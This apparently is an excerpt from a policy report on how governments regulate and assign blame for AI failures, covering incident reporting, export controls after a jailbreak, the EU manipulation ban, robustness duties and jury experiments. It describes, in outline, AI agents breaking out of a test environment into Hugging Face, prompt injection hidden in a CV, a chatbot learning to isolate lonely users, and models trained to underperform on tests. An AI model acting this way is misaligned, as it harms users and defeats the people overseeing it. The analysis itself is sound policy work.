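| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | Disputed, because of the harm required and the exclusion for testing before release |
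| EU Code of Practice | Includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed the Code | Probably reportable by OpenAI, unless the exclusion for testing applies |
| GDPR | Security breach affecting personal data, whether accidental or unlawful | Organisation responsible for the data | Reportable by Hugging Face if the agents reached personal data covered by the GDPR and people's rights were at risk |
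| California data breach law | An unauthorised person acquires certain personal information | Organisation that holds the data | Hugging Face must notify residents if the agents took such information |
| NIS2 | Significant incident affecting an important service | Provider of the service | Reportable by Hugging Face if it is within the directive's scope and the disruption or damage was serious enough |
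| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer of the product | Too early to apply, but a similar attack today might oblige the maker of the flawed software to report |

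## Which regulator takes charge when a failure is called a security or a manipulation problem?

The office that receives an incident report often has no power over the model involved. Other agencies do, and which of them can act depends partly on the kind of failure. In the United States, national security officials have taken charge of models that are good at hacking, while AI that manipulates people falls mostly to consumer protection agencies. The EU AI Act covers both problems in separate articles that take effect on different dates.

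### A classified test of hacking ability

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers AI models before their release. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It leaves this decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult other officials, including the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

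The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30 days run before the release to those partners, not before the public release. Section 3 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

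A developer can refuse to take part but cannot stop the NSA from classifying its model, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has pointed out (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). The classification imposes no duties by itself, so it matters mainly because the government has other ways to put pressure on developers.

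Selecting models by their hacking ability leaves gaps. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that encourages teenagers to harm themselves, is not covered if it is bad at hacking. The test also seems to measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would presumably have scored highly, but so would an equally skilled model that stayed inside its test environment. The review might also have come too late to prevent that break-in, which happened during internal testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release.

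### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter that required a licence before any foreign national could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This applied even to foreign nationals in the US, including Anthropic's employees. Fable was for general use, while Mythos had the same underlying abilities with fewer safeguards and went only to selected users. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

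The cause was apparently a jailbreak. According to the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

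The administration disagreed. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic says.

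Many bug bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks, so they would have paid nothing for this report. Yet two products were taken off the market worldwide for more than two weeks because the same weakness was treated as a threat to national security.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce's letter cited two provisions as its legal basis. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

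Both provisions concern exports, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether any export occurred. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

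The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but no court appears to have ruled on these arguments.

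The security label mattered because it gave officials a way to use export law. If they had worried that Fable was making lonely users dependent on it, they could hardly have cited Chinese military intelligence. The complaint would probably have gone to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general, who would normally have to build a case before forcing a product off the market. The Commerce Department only had to send a letter, and Kessler said such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

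### Is this licensing in practice?

Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and relaxed the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company launched the model for everyone on 9 July, after the administration gave its approval.

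Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to licensing. He says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also described a "de facto licensing regime" to Semafor.

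This is a fair description of how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will not treat a government request as optional. But the legal basis for a general licensing system is weak. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that could support compulsory permits, and expects that courts would quickly block them. Axios reports that the framework also excludes open models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

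A licensing law would usually provide published criteria and a right of appeal. Developers have neither here, so they may be worse off than under such a law. In its June statement, Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Conner also wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

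### What changed at the renamed safety institutes

In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems. Both bodies test models and advise officials who have regulatory powers, but neither is a regulator.

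The UK institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, but it had already been testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December covered political persuasion and people's use of chatbots for emotional support. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's launch. The clearest loss was work on bias, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticised the government for excluding.

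In January 2025, under its old name, CAISI published tests of how easily planted instructions could hijack AI agents. It continued this work that September with similar tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that agents built on one of them were about 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. The same evaluation measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which reflected the new interest in foreign AI.

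CAISI's findings may now have more serious consequences for developers. When reporters asked whether his bureau had analyzed the Anthropic models itself, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job. The new name probably did not cause this change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy, from AI safety under an order that President Biden issued and Trump rescinded in January 2025 to AI security under the new order.

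### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people. A regulator has to show all of the following:

- Someone placed the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
- The system used subliminal techniques, which work without a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These techniques had the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
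- This caused someone to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused significant harm to that person or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" raises the question of whose purpose counts. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to tell lonely users that their friends secretly dislike them. Nobody at the company asked for this or knew about it.

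The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. Their examples include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or discover during training that manipulating people gets better feedback. On this reading, the company could not avoid the ban just by showing that the chatbot had learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The Act's preamble adds that no one needs to have intended the harm. But the guidelines are not binding, and the company could still argue in court that "purposefully" must refer to a person's purpose.

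An outsider's attack could give the company a better defence. According to the preamble, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from external factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. A company might cite this if an outsider planted the instructions that made its chatbot manipulative. However, developers now expect prompt injection, so the company would have to explain why it could not have foreseen the attack.

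The harm requirement excludes many unpleasant practices. A chatbot that flatters someone into buying a cheap subscription probably does not cause significant harm, but one that cuts a depressed user off from friends and family might. Ordinary persuasion, including honest advertising, remains lawful.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced a fine under it. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR for failings such as the lack of effective age checks and of a proper legal basis for using people's data. Such failings are much easier to prove than that a system distorted someone's decision, which may be why the first big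 penalty against a companion chatbot came from a privacy regulator.

### Manipulation on a large scale

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to always assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

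The Code and the ban therefore cover different cases. A chatbot that drives a single user to a harmful decision could violate Article 5 without posing a risk on the scale the Code describes. A model that could run a persuasive election campaign might have to be tested under the Code before it had misled any voters. National authorities are the main enforcers of the ban, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the models.

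Developers have classified the risk of manipulation differently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and other measures. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent framework that September. OpenAI's approach relies more on controlling users' conduct, and Google DeepMind's on testing the model. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it has still agreed to assess the risk for models it offers in the EU.

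### Deception under US consumer law

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI, but the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Deceptive practices involve statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Unfair practices cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

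If the companion chatbot's maker advertised it as good for lonely people while knowing that it isolated them, the FTC could bring a deception case. If the company had promised nothing, the agency would probably have to rely on unfairness and prove injury. The chatbot's false statements to users might also count as deception by the company, but this argument is less well tested than one based on advertising.

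The FTC has had more success with false claims about AI than with AI that manipulates people. DoNotPay, which had sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in February 2025. In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department alleging that Snap's My AI chatbot posed risks to young users, but no public lawsuit appears to have followed. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots for a study, without accusing them of wrongdoing. State attorneys general have gone further and sued chatbot makers for deception.

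The FTC has also changed its mind about holding a toolmaker responsible for its customers' misuse. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr accepted an order that barred it from selling such a service. Although the tool and the statute were the same, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025 under new leadership, partly because it no longer thought the complaint showed a violation of the law.

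### Resistance to attack as a design duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act avoids much of the argument about whether tricking an AI system is hacking. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information.

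A job applicant might add a line of white text to a CV, telling any AI that reads it to rank the applicant first. US hacking law would probably not cover this, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not the applicant counts as a hacker. The Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, so the maker must take appropriate steps to stop such tricks from working. Article 15 also requires robustness against errors and faults that involve no attacker.

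The wholesaler's email assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so its maker would have no duty under Article 15 to protect the customer records. A maker could also argue that the article does not cover a customer who jailbreaks a system from their own account, because that customer is not an unauthorised third party.

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to cover hiring software and similar systems from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, regulators cannot penalise a company for breaching Article 15, even if its software is easy to trick.

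### The case for the security label

The practical argument for treating AI failures as security problems is that governments already have agencies, powers and staff for security. The NSA can test models with classified knowledge of real attacks, and the Commerce Department can act within a day. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, regards the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing as the most important in President Trump's order. But it argues that the order also creates a government benchmark for measuring when a model has become dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need. It calls this a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order.

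Security specialists are also used to sharing information about weaknesses. The order set up a clearinghouse to check reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure if the information is timely and useful. Bove reports that, after the export controls, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Engineers have long used such scales for ordinary vulnerabilities.

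Peter Kyle, the British minister who renamed the UK institute, made the more political argument that a government's main job was to keep its citizens safe, and that the institute would help against people who wanted to use AI to attack the country. This is a good reason to study attackers, but it does not explain why the institute should stop studying bias, which can lose someone a job or a loan without any attacker.

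### The case against it

The most common objection to the framework is its secrecy. The administration showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 4 August but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In June, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approval system as "opaque, almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS). Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

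The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and its legal basis on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

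The government withheld the framework under three exemptions from the freedom of information law. One covers classified national security information. Another covers internal deliberations and could apply to any policy, so the security label explains only part of the secrecy.

There are good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on it and a criminal could learn which abilities matter most. These reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to the American models it tests.

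The other objection is that security agencies look for attackers, while many AI failures have none. Bias, the subject of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint, is one example. In another, Adam Raine's parents describe a danger that came from ChatGPT's ordinary replies to their son, which a test of cyber capabilities would not have detected. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps even within cybersecurity if major developers decline to take part or the government defines covered models too narrowly.

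## Do the words change whom people blame?

Even when a label has no legal effect, it might influence the people applying the law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating machines as if they were human, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Experiments on wording give this concern only limited support. No published study appears to have tested whether people blame a company less when it says its AI was "hacked" than when it says the AI "malfunctioned".

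### A tool or an artist

In October 2018 Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500. Christie's said an algorithm had created it, and the money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective. Obvious had apparently made light changes to code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who received nothing. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used a similar story to test whether how an AI system is described affects who gets credit or blame.

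About 320 people recruited online read about a picture that either sold at a prestigious auction or infringed copyright and led to a fine. Half read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and the rest read that the AI was itself an artist. They then rated each party's responsibility and divided the award or fine among the people involved.

Readers of the "agent" version held the AI and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less responsible. The reported statistics imply shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to moderate. The effect on money was larger, at about 0.6 standard deviations less for the artist and 0.5 more for the technologist.

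The human-like description therefore moved responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who built it. If people judge accidents the same way, a developer that calls its product an autonomous agent may shift blame from its customers to itself.

However, the two stories differed in more than their wording. In the "agent" version, the AI took actions that the artist took in the other version, so readers may have been responding to different facts. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

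### Human-like language without different facts

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the US several pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited into two versions that were meant to differ only in language. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

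The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit an effect of wording versus no effect. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility. For the articles on language models alone, the evidence also favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility, but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI's. They cite two earlier studies that likewise found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on how people judged AI products.

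This is the best evidence against a strong effect of wording, but the rankings may be hard to shift with any general article. Of the 815 participants, 97 read alarming articles about the dangers of AI instead, to check that one reading session could change people's opinions. These articles made readers gloomier about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but did not noticeably change how they ranked the user's or the developer's responsibility. A company's statement about its own accident could have more influence than a general article, because it describes the event that people are judging.

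### Who chose to break the law

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, changed the facts instead of the language. Participants from the UK and the US read about someone hacking bank accounts and separately rated how much the person and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Average blame for the person | Average blame for the AI |
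|---|---|---|
| A user told an AI to make money by hacking, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| A user told an AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI told a person to make money by hacking, and the person did | 87 | 57 |
| An AI told a person to make money, and the person chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When either the user or the AI was innocent, participants mostly blamed the one that chose to hack. When both took part knowingly, participants blamed the user more. The user's average blame was 37 points lower when the AI, rather than the user, had thought of hacking, a much larger effect than any that Hou and colleagues found for wording.

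A label could still have a large effect if it leads people to assume different facts, as it may when they hear only the label. "User misuse" suggests the first row of the table, while "rogue AI" suggests the second or third.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story. This lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for skipping security tests as for running them and ignoring the results. Jurors may therefore care less than lawyers do about whether a company knew of a danger or failed to look for it.

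Carro and Lagnado came closest to testing how a description affects blame when they split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user only asked for money in both versions. A technical account of an AI system's parts might therefore reduce the blame placed on its user. But the two figures come from groups recruited for separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

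There is less evidence about the words "malfunction" and "misuse". In a survey described in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, 63.4% of respondents held the manufacturer responsible when a "technical malfunction" in a partly autonomous robot harmed a patient. The survey did not test other names for the same harm, so it cannot show how much the word affected the answers. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), a qualitative study, found that people often blamed the user even when they thought the AI had behaved badly. One participant said that "you can always just walk away". Some jurors may therefore accept a company's argument that the user was to blame.

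### Mock jurors who blame the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the blame that people would like to assign to the AI itself. In their study, 199 mock jurors in the US each judged two stories, from a set that included a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted a business's files, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI.

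Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the files and saw no reason to blame its company separately. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

With the AI excluded, jurors moved some of its share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Part of this was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the user or the victim in 27% of answers. For example, one juror had assigned 40% to the company, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. With the AI excluded, the juror assigned 30% to the company and 25%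 to the victim.

This matters for laws such as California's AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A juror may still believe that it did, and the law has no rule for who should receive the AI's share of the blame. In Florida, a claimant who is more than half at fault generally recovers nothing, so assigning the victim a few more percentage points of fault could decide the case.

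Jurors who saw the AI systems they used every day as more human were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. The correlations were about 0.1 and might be zero. This casts some doubt on the idea that human-like language shifts blame by making a machine seem like a person. Epstein and colleagues had found a clearer link, but they asked people about the AI in the story rather than the AI systems in their daily lives.

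### Doctors, drivers and judges

Experiments on medicine and driving also vary the facts rather than the words, but they show what could happen if someone successfully claims that the machine was responsible.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysed answers from 1,356 US adults about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose harmed a patient. Participants rated how reasonable the choice was on a scale from 1 to 7. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, doctors who followed it scored 5.77 and those who rejected it scored 3.87, a large difference of 1.14 standard deviations. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, doctors who followed it still scored slightly higher, by 0.31 standard deviations. A developer may therefore struggle to blame a user who followed its product's advice.

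Self-driving cars seem to attract more blame than human drivers when they are the only ones at fault. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 article in a Yale law journal, reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an identical accident. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University in which people blamed the manufacturer more and thought the victim deserved more compensation when automation had caused a crash.

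The pattern changes when a human also makes a mistake. People then tend to blame the driver more than the car, according to the University of Exeter's *Public blame accidents on drivers more than their automated cars* (2019). Saying "the AI did it" could therefore be expensive for a manufacturer unless a careless person can also be blamed.

### Do metaphors change laws?

Descriptions of AI may also influence legislators. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI and the policies each might encourage. For example, calling AI a product suggests product safety rules, while calling it a "vulnerable attack surface" draws attention to hacking and spoofing. Maas argues that metaphors influence what people invent, what researchers study, which issues reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts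 respond.

Most of the evidence comes from case studies. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and Maas says this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, US courts tended to compare censorship by search engines with newspaper editorials. These accounts are plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened under a different metaphor. People who already want a particular law may also choose the metaphor that suits it. Maas notes that social media platforms have resisted being called "media companies", a name that could bring them under different rules.

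Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people read descriptions of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus emphasised public-health measures more, but most people in both groups still favoured law and order. The review therefore shows that a metaphor can influence opinions about policy, but offers little proof that metaphors alone change laws.

### In court and before a case gets there

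A trial should weaken the effect of a label because each side can attack the other's description. California's lawyers have already attacked the word "rogue", and the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* heard both sides' accounts before dividing the fault. Jurors also see documents and hear experts, so they have to assume less.

Legal instructions are a less reliable safeguard, because telling mock jurors that an AI cannot be at fault sometimes increased the victim's share of the fault. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that jurors rarely changed their findings to get a particular financial result. When the researchers showed jurors how percentages of fault translated into money, only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that greatly changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in a comparison group that learned about rules without such thresholds. One of the ten came from a juror who cut the victim's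 share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

The effect of jury deliberation is harder to predict because the participants in these experiments judged alone. Other jurors might correct someone who had misunderstood "hacked", or a confident juror might persuade the rest to adopt the word. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* found only a small tendency to blame machine drivers more than human ones, but predicts that media coverage and social influence will magnify it.

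Labels probably matter more before a case reaches court. An engineer may spend only a few minutes on a report whose title calls the problem "social engineering", and a regulator may first learn of an incident from the company's own statement. Both can investigate further, but the first description may lead them not to. Training may not protect them fully, since even experienced judges treated self-driving cars differently from human drivers. Written criteria should help if they are based on what an attack can do rather than what it is called. There appears to be no experiment on how labels affect prosecutors, regulators or engineers who sort reports, so this conclusion rests on reasoning rather than data.

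### The missing experiment

A direct test could use the wholesaler's email assistant. Everyone would read the same full account of the hidden instructions, the clerk's request and the 4,000 leaked records. Four groups would each read a different additional sentence, saying that hackers had attacked the assistant, that a stranger had manipulated it, that the clerk had misused it or that it had malfunctioned. A fifth group would read no additional sentence. Participants would divide the fault among the stranger, the clerk, the wholesaler and the software company, and set the damages. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

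Participants should also say what they think happened, such as whether the stranger got past a password. If "hacked" reduced the company's blame only among people who wrongly believed the stranger had done so, a lawyer could counter the word with evidence. Evidence would be a weaker remedy if the word reduced blame even among people who understood the facts.

The researchers could repeat the test with only a two-sentence company statement, to imitate what an official might see first. They could also repeat it with opposing lawyers, a judge's instructions and groups of jurors who deliberate. They should also send working security engineers identical vulnerability reports under different titles and count how many the engineers accept under each title.
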